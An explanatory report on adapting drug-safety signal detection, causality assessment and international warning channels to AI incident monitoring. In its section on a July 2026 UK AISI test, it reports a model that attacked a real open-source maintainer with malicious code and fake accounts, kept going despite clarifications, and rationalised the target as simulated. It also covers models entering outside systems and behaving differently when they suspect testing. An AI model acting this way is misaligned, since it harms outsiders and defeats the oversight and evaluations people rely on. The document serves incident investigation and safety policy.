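*vigiRank for statistical signal detection in pharmacovigilance* (Caster, Sandberg and colleagues, 2017) gives an invented example of eight reports linking a drug to an adverse event. The pair is reported disproportionately often, three reports are nearly complete, three are recent, three include a written account, and four countries have more reports than expected. The total is −1.45, which gives a score of 0.19. A pair with disproportionate reporting alone scores 0.023, and the highest possible score is 0.34.

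UMC began to use vigiRank in 2014. In the first round, staff looked at the 194 highest-ranked pairs they could assess and passed 18 to specialists, who confirmed 6 as safety signals. Between 2009 and 2013, when UMC selected pairs by the IC alone, 1,592 initial assessments produced 19 signals. The rate rose from one signal for every 84 pairs to one for every 32.

The improvement is large but is based on only six signals. UMC also changed its staff and procedures between the two periods. With vigiRank, staff started at the top of a ranked list, while the old method had them review every pair that passed a threshold for the first time. Caster and colleagues acknowledge that this difference could explain part of the gain. Both tests covered only fairly new drugs, serious reactions and pairs with at most 30 reports.

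An AI database could use the same idea but would need different points, because UMC derived its points from past drug signals and no comparable record of confirmed AI signals exists. Geographic spread could be misleading, since a service like the farmer's pesticide line may operate in just one country. A cluster of well-documented poisonings there would be urgent despite scoring poorly on spread.

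### What happens when one AI model dominates

Disproportionality works well for medicines because VigiBase covers thousands of drugs, most of which each account for a tiny share of the reports. The market for AI chatbots is much more concentrated.

Suppose a shared AI database holds 1,000 reports. One model accounts for 700 of them, and 100 reports describe dangerous medical advice. The expected count for the model and this event is 700 × 100 / 1,000 = 70. Even if all 100 reports name the model, the IC is only

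IC = log₂(100.5 / 70.5) ≈ 0.51

If a product accounts for a share s of all reports, its observed count for any one harm can be at most 1/s times the expected count, so its IC cannot exceed about log₂(1/s). For a product that accounts for 70% of reports, the observed count can be at most 100/70, or 1.43, times the expected count.

| Product's share of all reports | Highest possible ratio of observed to expected reports | Highest possible IC |
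|---|---|---|
| 0.2% (the drug in the earlier example) | 500 | 9.0 |
| 10% | 10 | 3.3 |
| 60% | 1.67 | 0.74 |
| 70% | 1.43 | 0.51 |
| 80% | 1.25 | 0.32 |

The dominant model could still pass the usual threshold, but by the approximation above, 90 of the 100 reports would have to name it before the lower bound rose above zero. If there were only ten reports of dangerous medical advice, the model would not pass even if all ten named it.

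A developer's highest possible IC can also change with its market share. According to *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's share of chatbot users fell from around 80% to around 60% during 2024 and 2025. If its share of reports had also fallen from 80% to 60%, its highest possible IC would have risen from 0.32 to 0.74 without any change in how safe its models were.

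The PRR has no such ceiling, because it compares the model only with its competitors. But it becomes unstable when those competitors have so few reports. The PRR is 3.9 if 90 of the 100 reports name the dominant model, and 8.1 if 95 do.

A dominant model's reports can also mask its competitors' faults, as statin reports did with venlafaxine. Suppose 90 of the 100 reports of dangerous advice name the dominant model and 5 name a small one that has only 20 reports in total. The small model's expected count is 2, and the lower bound of its IC is about −0.4. If analysts remove the dominant model's reports, the expected count falls to 0.67 and the lower bound rises to about 0.7, so the small model stands out. This step is easy and worth doing routinely, but it provides no information about the dominant model.

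Comparing models cannot reveal a fault they all share. If every chatbot is equally likely to misread a dosage table, each will have about as many reports of that error as expected, and the IC will stay near zero no matter how many people are harmed.

### Comparing versions of the same model

Analysts can lower a dominant model's share of the reports by treating each version as a separate product. Suppose 100 of the model's 700 reports concern a version released last month, and 40 of those describe dangerous medical advice. The expected count is 100 × 100 / 1,000 = 10 and the observed count is 40, so the IC is 1.95, the same as for the drug and liver failure. The IC's ceiling is 3.3 for this version, compared with 0.51 for the model as a whole.

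This works only if the reports identify the version, which users rarely know. The comparison can also mislead for the same reason as the one between insulin and stroke. If the developer offers the new version free and keeps the old one for paying customers, more teenagers or people who cannot afford a doctor may use the new one. They might ask riskier questions and suffer more harm even if both versions answered equally well. A new version may also get extra reports because journalists and enthusiasts are testing it.

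Splitting reports by language or type of user could also help. *Paediatric safety signals identified in VigiBase* describes eight safety signals found by screening reports about children. Five were new suspected reactions that also mattered for adults but did not stand out in VigiBase as a whole. For AI, an analyst who screened only reports of conversations in one African language might find a fault that would not stand out among millions of English reports. But every split leaves fewer reports in each group, and more comparisons produce more false alarms.

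### Rates per use

AI monitoring could use something drug-safety staff usually lack, which is reliable usage figures, because developers know how much people use their models. If one model has 700 reports from 700 million conversations and another has 50 from 5 million, the first has 1 report per million conversations and the second has 10. These are still rates of reports, so comparing them would be misleading if one developer made reporting much easier than the other. But such a rate has no ceiling, and it can reveal a fault that all models share if it is unacceptably high.

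Mengesha and colleagues show how far an outsider can get with published figures. They begin with a precisely worded question that sets out who is at risk, what exposes them, which harm to count and over what period. They then estimate the total harm and the amount of use in two periods and calculate

change in harm per use = (harm in period 2 / harm in period 1) / (use in period 2 / use in period 1)

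A trend is labelled "escalating" if use and harm per use both rise, and "receding" if both fall. If use rises but harm per use falls, the trend is "mitigating". If use falls but harm per use rises, it is "concentrating". When the evidence is too weak to tell, the trend is labelled "unclassifiable".

Their main example concerns Americans who talk to chatbots about suicide or self-harm. They wanted to know in how many of these conversations the chatbot encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them. OpenAI had reported that about 0.15% of its users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that newer versions of its model gave far fewer undesirable answers in difficult conversations of this kind. From these figures, Mengesha and colleagues estimated that about 60% of the answers were undesirable until July 2025, about 20% in August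 and September, and about 8% from October. They assumed that other companies' chatbots behaved the same way.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Conversations with an undesirable answer | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Share with an undesirable answer | 60% | 33% | × 0.56 |

The trend is "mitigating", although the number of bad conversations grew by 1.6 million. A simulation that allowed for errors in the estimates gave weights of 59% to "mitigating", 32% to "unclassifiable" and 10% to "escalating". Even these weights may overstate the certainty, because OpenAI measured its own product, its figures may not fit companion chatbots designed to agree with their users, and the share of bad answers is probably higher in difficult conversations than in ordinary ones. The improvement from one version to the next is the most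 reliable part of the estimate, since OpenAI tested the versions on the same kind of conversation.

News reports would have given a very different picture. In the AI Incident Database, matching incidents rose from 2 in 2024 to 12 in 2025, but the estimated number of people or conversations in those incidents rose from 2 to between 10,014 and 110,025, almost entirely because of two general stories, one about OpenAI's statistics. In the OECD's monitor, after the researchers removed duplicates and general stories, individual cases rose from 1 to 3.

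A ministry in a small country could not repeat this calculation for its own citizens, because the figures cover the United States or the whole world. Developers would need to supply the number of conversations for each version, country and language, perhaps every month. They may consider these counts commercially sensitive, but the people running the database could use them to calculate rates without publishing the counts themselves. The larger problem is that developers would supply the figures used to judge their own products, so somebody independent would need the right to check them.

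### Trends over time

Analysts can also compare a model's current reports with its earlier ones. If reports of dangerous advice from the dominant model rise from 10 a month to 40 while its use doubles, the number of reports per use has doubled, whatever the model's market share. Mengesha and colleagues point out that a bias that stays the same in both periods cancels out. But a burst of publicity in the second period could produce the same increase.

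Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, tested whether trends in news-based databases match reality. They borrowed an approach from the monitoring of epidemics, in which officials often have to act on incomplete counts. They corrected the number of incidents for late reporting, the amount of use and media attention where they had the data, and then tried to place each kind of harm in one of six phases:

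- no known cases
- rare cases
- rapid growth without effective controls
- a steady high level without effective controls
- a steady but lower level with controls
- rare cases with controls

Abraham and colleagues compared self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database, which draws mostly on the news, with official reports from California. This was an unusually good test because companies that try out self-driving cars there must report every collision within ten days and report the cars' mileage every year.

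The two series hardly matched. The correlation between their monthly numbers was 0.12, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Allowing for delays of up to six months did not produce a significant match either. When the researchers assigned phases to each series separately, the phases agreed in 15% of months, compared with the 10% expected by chance. A government that relied on the news could hardly have told whether collisions were rising or falling.

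The number of incidents in the news stayed about level between late 2020 and late 2024, but mileage figures made it possible to calculate a rate, and incidents per million miles appeared to fall. The fall was not statistically significant, so it may be due to chance.

Abraham and colleagues did better when they read the incidents themselves and used what they knew about the industry. They could pick out the arrival of Waymo's cars, the expansion of its competitor Cruise in 2022, and Cruise's withdrawal after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in October 2023. They conclude that experts should decide which phase a harm is in, with statistics to help them. Their conclusion is sensible, but the exercise is weak evidence for it because they already knew how the events had turned out.

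They also applied the method to 296 deepfake incidents, in which people used AI to make fake images, audio or video. No official count of deepfake use exists, so they estimated it from the popularity of eight deepfake programs on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They estimated media attention from Google searches. After adjustment for both, the level of incidents rose in March 2022 and stayed high for the remaining 43 months, whereas the raw number did not surge until 2023. The result held when they changed the model's settings, but every version relied on the same rough measures, and a program's popularity among programmers may be a poor measure of how many criminals use it.

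The California comparison is a reason not to build an international system on news reports alone. It is weaker evidence about a pool of reports from clinics, companies and users, which nobody has yet been able to test in this way.

### Harms that counting cannot catch

Some harms are too severe to wait for a pattern. If a model helps someone release a dangerous virus, there may be only one report. The formula is designed to guard against coincidences, so the lower bound of the IC will be negative for a single report, and the first catastrophe will not be flagged.

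Other harms never become separate reports. Someone rejected for a job by a biased AI system may not know that the system was involved, and someone dependent on a chatbot may not want to tell anybody. Mengesha and colleagues recommend surveys and company data for harms this private or widespread. They also found that deliberate misuse is especially hard to measure, because attackers do not announce themselves and failed attacks go unreported. They labeled the trends in AI cyberattacks and deepfake scams "unclassifiable" as a result.

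To help catch rare, grave reactions, EMA keeps a list of designated medical events, which its *Signal management* describes as inherently serious and often caused by medicines. EMA and the national authorities give reports of these events special attention whatever the statistics show, because even a single case is a good reason to look closer. The list leaves out conditions that are common in the general population, such as heart attacks, because so many people have them anyway that a single case is weak evidence against a drug.

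An AI database could have a similar list of events, and staff would read the first report of any of them as soon as it arrived. The list should include a model copying its own weights to an outside server, switching off its monitoring, breaking into another organisation's systems or giving working instructions for a biological weapon. Most of these cannot happen without an AI system, so one credible report is much stronger evidence of AI harm than one report of fraud or bad advice. The list would need regular revision, or it would soon have gaps like the one that left the Hugging Face hack outside California's law. EMA reviews its list as it gains experience and does not treat it as complete. Staff at an AI database would also need permission to flag unusual reports that match nothing on the list.

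## Judging whether the product caused the harm

Screening gives the Uppsala Monitoring Centre (UMC) a list of drug-reaction pairs. People then judge whether the drug is a likely cause of the reaction, a step called causality assessment. According to UMC's *Clinical assessment*, its signal team works on this with outside clinical experts. They prioritize pairs that could matter most for public health, assess the reports one by one and then as a group, and search the scientific literature. They then decide whether the evidence is strong enough to communicate a signal.

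### Reading a single case

For each report, the assessors ask what else could have made the patient ill. In *Principles of Signal Detection*, slides for a UMC training course, Caduff-Janosa (2013) tells them to check the order of events, the patient's medical history, other medicines and other possible diagnoses. They also read the product's labels from several countries, because one country's label may already list a reaction that another's leaves out.

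Two observations are especially useful in judging whether a drug caused a reaction. In a positive dechallenge, the reaction ends after the patient stops taking the drug, as the woman's jaundice did when her doctor stopped the joint-pain tablet. This is far from conclusive, since many illnesses clear up by themselves. In a positive rechallenge, the patient takes the drug again and the reaction returns, which is harder to explain as coincidence because the reaction has now followed the drug twice.

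Doctors rarely try a rechallenge after a serious reaction, because a second liver injury could kill the patient. But one can happen by accident, for example if the woman recovers from her jaundice at home, travels abroad and receives the same ingredient under the name Morvexa.

The WHO-UMC system sorts single cases into six categories. The right-hand column shows how different facts would move the woman's case between them.

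| Category | Main requirements | The jaundice case |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | Plausible timing, no other explanation, a plausible response to stopping, a clearly defined event and, if necessary, a positive rechallenge | The jaundice returned when she took Morvexa |
| Probable | Reasonable timing, other causes unlikely, improvement after stopping | The case as her doctor reported it |
| Possible | Reasonable timing, but a disease or another drug could also explain the event | She also drank heavily |
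| Unlikely | Improbable timing, and other plausible explanations | The jaundice began an hour after her first tablet |
| Conditional | More information is needed and may still arrive | The hepatitis tests are not back yet |
| Unassessable | Information is missing or contradictory, and nobody can supply it | The report has no dates and the clinic has closed |

Assessors choose a category by judgement, so two of them can disagree about the same case. The Naranjo scale, published in 1981, uses fixed points instead. The woman would get 2 points because the jaundice followed the tablet, 1 because it improved after she stopped, 2 because the doctor found no other cause, and 1 if blood tests confirmed the liver injury. Her total of 6 falls in the "probable" range of 5 to 8. A positive rechallenge would raise it to 8, one point short of "definite". Fixed points make assessors more consistent but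 make it harder to account for an unusual detail that an experienced doctor would notice. Researchers had published at least 34 methods by 2008 and still do not agree on the best one.

### Montelukast and sunlight

Assessors build on single cases, as in UMC's 2009 signal linking the asthma drug montelukast to abnormal skin reactions to sunlight. In four of the 16 reports behind the signal, the reaction subsided after the patient stopped taking the drug (a positive dechallenge). In two of those four, it returned when the patient took the drug again (a positive rechallenge).

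A skin reaction to sunlight has many possible causes, including other medicines and a sunny month. The weather could explain some of the cases in which the reaction faded after patients stopped the drug, since a rash may also fade when summer ends. It is less likely to explain the two cases in which the reaction returned when patients took the drug again.

Under the WHO-UMC system, those two cases could reach "certain" if the reports ruled out other explanations. The other two with a positive dechallenge could reach "probable". The remaining twelve could not rise above "possible" without evidence of what happened when the patient stopped taking the drug. Caduff-Janosa's rule of thumb is that a signal needs about three index cases, which are fully documented reports with a positive dechallenge or rechallenge and little else to explain the reaction. Four of the montelukast reports were candidates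 for index cases.

For the group as a whole, UMC uses nine considerations that the British statistician Austin Bradford Hill set out in 1965. Some of them supported a link with montelukast. The reaction followed the drug, doctors in eight countries had seen it, and the two rechallenges were a kind of small experiment. Strength of association did not support a link, since VigiBase held fewer reports of the drug and reaction together than expected. Other considerations are whether larger doses cause worse reactions, whether a biological mechanism is plausible and whether similar drugs have the same effect. Hill did not intend the list as a checklist with a minimum score, so a weak statistical association did not rule montelukast out as the cause.

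The Uppsala Monitoring Centre's *What is a signal?* says that the information in a signal may change substantially as more data accumulate. Waiting for more cases of the montelukast reaction would have strengthened the evidence but delayed the warning. Caduff-Janosa calls this a dilemma and adds that a very serious risk can justify protective measures before anyone confirms the signal.

### Rerunning an AI system

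The farmer's poisoning raises two separate questions. Did the advice service recommend ten times the correct dose, and if so, why? And did that dose make the farmer ill?

The second question is medical, and the drug categories suit it fairly well. A doctor would check whether the symptoms fit the pesticide, how soon they began, and whether the farmer had used other chemicals or sprayed without gloves.

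For the first question, AI investigators have an advantage over doctors. A doctor cannot observe what would have happened to the woman if she had never taken the tablets. An investigator who has the log and the same version of the model can ask it the farmer's question a thousand times, then change one condition and repeat the test. The results below are invented.

| Change to the original conditions | Answers with a tenfold dose, per 1,000 runs |
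|---|---|
| None | 180 |
| Remove one web page from the search results | 3 |
| Ask the question in English | 175 |
| Use the model version that replaced the original | 160 |

Removing the page is a dechallenge, and restoring it is a rechallenge that endangers nobody. About 98% of the wrong answers depend on that page. Suppose it gives the dose as "1,5" litres, with a decimal comma, and the model reads this as 15. The farmer's language makes almost no difference, so an English test with web search could have caught the fault. The newer version of the model still makes the mistake, so a warning would still be relevant.

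Stored logs can also help investigators find more cases. After the developer Anthropic discovered that its models had entered outside systems during tests, it searched about 481 million transcripts. The search confirmed four incidents, including one that a first, narrower scan had missed (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026).

### The UK institute's replay of its July 2026 test

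The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has published a replay of a real incident. The incident happened during testing rather than ordinary public use of a released product, and the institute found no resulting harm.

In July 2026, UK AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models, according to its *Incident Report*. Each model had to solve a task such as finding a protected piece of data in a simulated network. To test the limits of what the models could do, the institute had allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. In 10 runs, models took 19 actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) also reports.

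In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public open-source project. It then created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer, the person who approves changes to the project. A human maintainer spotted the code and rejected it.

Mythos 5's written reasoning described its targets as "personas" in the exercise, which suggests that the model mistook a real person for part of the test. If so, correcting the mistake should stop the attack.

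Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They summarised the run up to the moment before the model submitted the code, as software routinely does when a task outgrows the amount of text a model can handle. In the summary, they replaced misleading words such as "persona" and added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test. The model then continued from the edited summary for up to 50 turns. A simulator without internet access produced the replies from websites and other tools. They ran 25 samples at each of nine levels of clarification, from none to 16.

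Even with all 16 clarifications in place, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample, counting those in which it only prepared a further attack. Yet when the researchers asked it directly, it needed only about four clarifications to answer, more often than not, that attacking would harm a real person and was outside the task. When they added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the 16 clarifications, it continued the attack in 3 of 25 samples.

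In drug-safety terms, correcting the supposed mistake was a negative dechallenge, meaning the behavior continued after the suspected cause was removed. The explicit ban stopped the behavior most of the time. With 25 samples, the true rate under the ban could plausibly be from 3% to 31%, but chance cannot explain a fall from 25 to 3.

The replay is good evidence that marking real people more clearly would not have been enough, although someone who had read only the original log might have concluded that the model was honestly confused and recommended doing so. It also shows why investigators should not take a model's explanation of its own behaviour as the cause. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of invalid argument in the models' answers about whether the maintainer was real, all favouring the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 often cited the project's instruction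 file for an AI coding assistant as evidence, although many human programmers keep such files.

The experiment started from a single run, so it cannot show how often Mythos 5 would attack in other work. An operator would also normally put a ban in the model's instructions, where it might work better than in a summary. The institute was investigating its own test, but it gave the transcripts to METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, for a separate review.

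The model was only one of several causes. Internet access made it possible to target people outside the test, and the institute had not told the models to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the task look impossible within the rules, but the behaviour also occurred in runs without that fault. This list of conditions is more useful to another country than a verdict that the model was "probably" responsible, because its officials can check which ones apply to their own systems.

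### What can prevent a replay

The institute still had the model, the transcript and access to the model's full reasoning, but the farmer's government would probably have none of these. If the developer has retired that version of the model and will not run it again, investigators can test only its successor, which may have lost the fault or gained a different one. Openly released models are easier to retest, since anyone can keep a copy.

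Missing context is just as damaging. The service might have given the farmer the wrong dose because it had stored something he or she said a month earlier and added it to the last question. Replaying that question alone would then produce the correct dose every time, and the investigators might wrongly clear the service.

Tools also change, and the web page with the decimal comma may have disappeared. Someone then has to reconstruct it or use a simulator to generate a substitute. Investigators should record which tool replies are original, because a fault that appears only with simulated ones is weak evidence about the real incident.

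Models also give different answers to the same question, so a few runs without a fault are weak evidence that the model doesn't have it. If a fault occurs in 2% of runs, there is a 36% chance that it won't appear in 50 runs (0.98^50). Investigators need 149 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it, and about 3,000 if it occurs once in a thousand runs. Repeating a short question about a crop that many times is cheap, but repeating a task that takes an agent hours can be expensive.

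Unlike a drug, a model can behave differently when it suspects it is being tested, so a test can make it look more or less harmful than it is in real use. It may do things it would avoid if real people were at risk because it believes it is in a simulation, or behave better than usual because it suspects its conduct is being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their main replay results because it showed too much awareness of the simulation. In a separate set of 100 simulated scenarios, its reasoning included the claim that its tools' replies were fabricated in 89% of runs.

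The same scenarios show how hard it can be to tell whether a developer has fixed a fault. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, and its successor, Mythos 5.1, in 0.3%. Anthropic may have fixed the fault, but its newer models also suspected much more often that someone was testing their conduct, which could also explain the drop. Järviniemi and colleagues could not separate the two explanations, and Anthropic and the institute disagree about which is right, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

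Later models have also shown awareness of being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that Anthropic linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, but said little about how the model's behaviour changed. Investigators can reduce this awareness by replaying real logs with as few changes as possible. If the harm does not recur but the model suspects a test, they should treat the replay as inconclusive.

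### Deliberate misuse

Some harm starts with a person who wants to cause it. Suppose a fraudster uses a chatbot to write messages to 5,000 pensioners, and 40 of them lose their savings.

Drug safety offers a partial precedent, since EU law counts harm from misuse, abuse and overdose as adverse reactions. Recording the fraud in the same way would not require accusing anyone, and it would alert other countries to a trick that got past the model's safeguards and would probably work there too. The police may catch the fraudster without ever telling another government how the safeguards failed.

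The objection is that in fraud cases it is often impossible to tell whether the product caused the harm. The fraudster might have written the same messages without a chatbot. Dechallenge, which means withdrawing the product to see whether the harm stops, is very weak evidence because a fraudster whose account is closed can move to another chatbot. The fraud then continues even though the first chatbot contributed to it. The number of reports would also depend heavily on how active criminals were, and others could learn the method from a detailed report.

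When someone uses a model to commit fraud, investigators can replay the request to measure how often the model complies when its safeguards should have stopped it. This is easier than judging whether the model caused the harm, because it doesn't require establishing what the fraudster would otherwise have done. The shared database could accept misuse cases with the compliance rate and a note of the person's role, and leave the causality category blank. Other countries would learn about the weak safeguard, and the courts would decide who was responsible for the crime.

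### A suicide after long chatbot use

Causation is even harder to judge when a harm has several human causes. Suppose a 24-year-old man with depression loses his job, stops seeing his friends and spends hours a day talking to a chatbot. After three months he takes his own life, and his family finds conversations in which the chatbot agreed that nobody would miss him.

Investigators can rerun the conversations and measure how often each version of the model gives such answers, but they cannot find out whether the man would have lived if he had used a better chatbot. His death also rules out a dechallenge, which means stopping the product to see whether the harm subsides. Because his depression and the loss of his job could also explain what happened, the case would rate "possible" at most under the WHO-UMC system. Nearly every similar case would get the same rating, so a foreign regulator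 would learn almost nothing from it.

The order of events is also weak evidence of cause. About 9 in every 100,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year. Among 100 million chatbot users with that average rate, about 9,000 would die by suicide in a year even if the chatbot had no effect. People in distress may also be more likely to use a chatbot, just as people with diabetes are more likely to take insulin.

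Drug-safety centres already accept cases in which the patient's illness may be to blame, so a system modelled on them could also accept such deaths when the chatbot's role is uncertain. Some would exclude them because families and courts could mistake "possible" for a finding of blame, and because the records would contain some of people's most private conversations. These are better reasons to restrict access and word the categories carefully than to refuse the reports. If nobody collected the deaths, a version that regularly encouraged suicidal users could stay in use in dozens of countries without anyone connecting the cases. Investigators can establish what the chatbot answered but often can't determine how much it contributed to the death, so the record should keep the two separate.

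Comparing groups can sometimes show whether a product caused harm when individual cases cannot. Individual suicides among people taking antidepressants are hard to attribute to the drug, because the illness it treats is itself a cause of suicide. In 2004 the American medicines regulator pooled the results of 24 trials with more than 4,400 children and adolescents. Suicidal thoughts or behaviour occurred in about 4% of those who received an antidepressant and 2% of those who received a placebo, and no participants died by suicide.

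When AI developers release a new version to a random share of users first, they could run a comparable test by checking whether signs of crisis become more or less common in that group. It would be wrong to give anyone a version the developer expected to be more dangerous, but developers can run this test with a version they believe is safer. The comparison would capture only what users type, so information about deaths would still have to come from families, doctors and coroners.

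## Sending warnings to other countries

Once UMC's specialists have confirmed a signal, they have to get it to national authorities that may disagree about how much evidence is enough.

### The route of a UMC warning

The Uppsala Monitoring Centre (UMC) first sends a signal to national centres and regulators in the member countries through VigiLyze, the software they also use to search VigiBase. If one company is solely responsible for the drug, UMC tells that company too. The public hears later, through the WHO Pharmaceuticals Newsletter or a scientific journal, according to UMC's *Communicating signals*. This order gives regulators time to check their own records before patients start asking questions. The newsletter also covers what regulators around the world have done about particular medicines (WHO, 2026), so a small authority can see how others reacted.

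When thirty companies sell the same ingredient, each national regulator has to contact the ones in its own market. An AI model usually has a single developer, so the same rule would normally involve the developer early. But the rule would miss the companies that build services, such as the farmer's advice line, on the model, and sometimes only those companies can correct the fault.

UMC presents its signals as suspicions that vary widely in strength and usually need further investigation. A regulator that receives one can ask the manufacturer for data, alert doctors, change the leaflet, warn the public, withdraw the drug or do nothing for now. In the joint-pain example, one regulator added liver injury to the leaflet while the regulator in a neighbouring country waited, and both used the system as intended.

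UMC also sends few warnings, because most of the patterns its staff assess never become signals. An authority with two drug-safety officers can read every warning, which it could not do if UMC forwarded every suspicious pattern.

### Joint decisions in the European Union

EU countries go further and decide together what to do about a signal. One of them can take the lead on an ingredient, which means that its regulator watches EudraVigilance and confirms signals on behalf of the others. The Pharmacovigilance Risk Assessment Committee then assesses the signal and, as EMA explains, can recommend:

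- no action for the time being
- more evidence, such as another database search or a new safety study by the company
- regulatory action, such as a change to the leaflet or an urgent restriction on use

If the committee recommended adding liver injury to the joint-pain tablet's leaflet, EMA would publish the wording in every official EU language, plus Norwegian and Icelandic. The agency expects companies to follow these recommendations, so a patient in Estonia would then read the same warning as a patient in France. Under the WHO programme, each government decides whether to issue a warning and how to word it.

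Companies also have to look for signals themselves. A 2012 regulation required them to monitor EudraVigilance continuously, but from 2018 a pilot limited this duty to companies whose medicines contained ingredients on a short list. Implementing Regulation 2025/1466 ended the pilot and updated the requirements, which now cover every company with a medicine authorised in the European Economic Area. The requirements have applied in full since 12 February 2026, according to the trade newsletter RegIntelHub.

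A similar duty for AI would require developers to search a shared database for harm involving their own models, including cases that a clinic or service company had reported but that never appeared in the developers' logs. The committee would be harder to copy. EU countries can act on one recommendation because they share medicines law, but countries that rely on a foreign AI evaluation usually have no AI law in common. UMC's looser arrangement is more realistic for them.

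### When a warning can wait

Gathering evidence before a warning takes time, and people may be hurt meanwhile. A false warning can hurt people too, if it makes them give up something useful. Suppose that officials can settle whether a suspected harm is real by investigating for t days. Let p be the probability that it is real, h the number of injuries a day that a warning would prevent, and F the number that a false warning would cause. They should warn immediately if

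p × h × t > (1 − p) × F.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the suspicion about the joint-pain tablet has a 30% chance of being right, that a warning would prevent one liver injury a month if it is, and that the investigation takes six months. Waiting would then lead to an average of 0.3 × 1 × 6 = 1.8 preventable liver injuries. If a false warning drove patients to older painkillers that caused ten stomach bleeds, warning immediately would lead to an average of 0.7 × 10 = 7 bleeds, so UMC would do better to finish its investigation first.

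Now suppose that a fault in an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself) may be letting it break into other organisations' computers. The suspicion again has a 30% chance of being right. If it is right, a warning would prevent 40 break-ins a day. If it is wrong, a warning would lead companies to switch the agent off, causing 50 disruptions, each about as bad as a break-in. Warning immediately would therefore cause 0.7 × 50 = 35 needless disruptions on average, while each day of waiting would allow 0.3 × 40 = 12 break-ins on average. An investigation longer than three days would do more expected harm than an immediate warning.

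Nobody will know these numbers precisely, and repeated false alarms would also lead ministries to ignore the next warning, but the comparison still gives officials a rough way to sort harms. A chatbot that misreads decimal commas injures people one at a time, so officials can usually spend a few weeks on replays. They cannot always investigate for as long as UMC does, because a developer may replace the model before a six-month investigation ends. For stolen model weights or an agent that is attacking strangers, they need a channel that works within hours.

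### Notification of epidemics and nuclear accidents

Governments already have channels for warning each other about other dangers. The International Health Regulations require WHO's members to report certain outbreaks, and the 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident requires its parties to report certain radioactive releases.

| Channel | Trigger | Deadline | First recipient |
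|---|---|---|---|
| UMC signal | Specialists find the pooled evidence strong enough | When the assessment is finished | National centres and regulators |
| International Health Regulations | One case of a listed disease, or an event that meets two of four tests | 24 hours after the state has assessed the event | WHO |
| Nuclear convention | An accident whose radioactive release has crossed or may cross a border and could endanger another state | Immediately | The states at risk and the International Atomic Energy Agency |

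A state must notify WHO of even a single case of smallpox, polio caused by wild virus, SARS or any new subtype of human influenza. For any other event, officials ask whether it is serious, whether it is unusual, whether it could spread abroad and whether it could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. If at least two answers are yes, the state must notify WHO. WHO then passes on, in confidence, what other countries need to protect themselves.

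The Chernobyl disaster led to the nuclear convention. The reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government announced the accident two days later, after workers at a Swedish power station had detected radiation. Under the convention, a state must give the time, place and nature of an accident at once and supply further details as they become available.

Both treaties require much less evidence than a UMC signal does, since a country does not have to explain an outbreak before reporting it. If a government stays silent, the health regulations also let WHO follow up a newspaper story or a tip by asking the country to verify it. The country must give a first reply within 24 hours.

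Copying the 24-hour deadline for AI would achieve little unless developers also had to report quickly, because a government normally learns of an AI incident from the developer. Under California's SB 53, a developer has 15 days to report most critical incidents. If the United States then had 24 hours to tell other countries, those countries could still be waiting until day 16.

### Deciding which AI incidents to escalate

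An international channel also needs a rule for what goes into it. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, propose one for AI, partly modelled on the health regulations. Officials would work through eight questions:

1. Did an AI system contribute to the incident, and how confident are they that it did?
2. Do existing laws exclude this kind of case, as they may for military systems?
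3. Did a model help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did its weights leak, or did its developer lose control of it?
4. Does the incident share a root cause with other recent ones? If so, they assess the whole group together.
5. What kind of harm occurred, and does it reach one of the top two levels on a five-level scale?
6. Does containing it require several countries to work together?
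7. Has it caused permanent damage in one country that affects others?
8. If it was a near miss, did it reveal a fault that could affect other systems or countries?

There are three possible outcomes. "Escalate" means countries need to coordinate a response, "alert" means they should share information or offer help, and "discard" means no international response is necessary. Like a single case of smallpox, a positive answer to the third question leads to escalation even if no one has been hurt.

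Officials would probably issue an alert about the farmer's poisoning if another country ran the same service, and discard the case otherwise. Two nights in hospital is unlikely to reach the top two levels of severity. If investigators had found forty poisonings in three countries, all caused by the same misreading of decimal commas, officials could use the fourth question to judge them as one large incident.

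Gomez and colleagues applied the questions to ten cases, asking at each step what officials could have known. They classified five as "escalate", two as "alert" and three as "discard". The clearest case for escalation was a state-sponsored spying campaign in which hackers used Anthropic's Claude Code against critical infrastructure in several countries. An exposed database of 1.5 million access tokens led to an alert because little harm had followed, but an attacker could have used it to cause a great deal.

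One troubling case among those discarded was an alleged plot to use ricin, a poison, which Indian authorities had stopped. It failed at the first question because nobody had confirmed whether AI played a part. A doctor may report a drug on suspicion alone, and there is good reason to allow the same for a poison plot, because the Indian police might not know which chatbot a suspect had used, but a developer abroad could check its logs if asked. Sending a low-level alert would take little effort.

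The test is also undemanding, because the same group wrote the questions, chose the cases and judged the answers. Other assessors might have judged differently. Two of the escalations look doubtful, those for sexualised deepfakes made with the chatbot Grok and for psychological harm to chatbot users. Gomez and colleagues report that both passed the severity question when they pooled the individual cases, but that neither reached the fourth level in any single category of harm when they applied the scale's numerical descriptions. Distress and humiliation do not fit a scale designed around injuries and money, so the result depended on the assessors' judgement.

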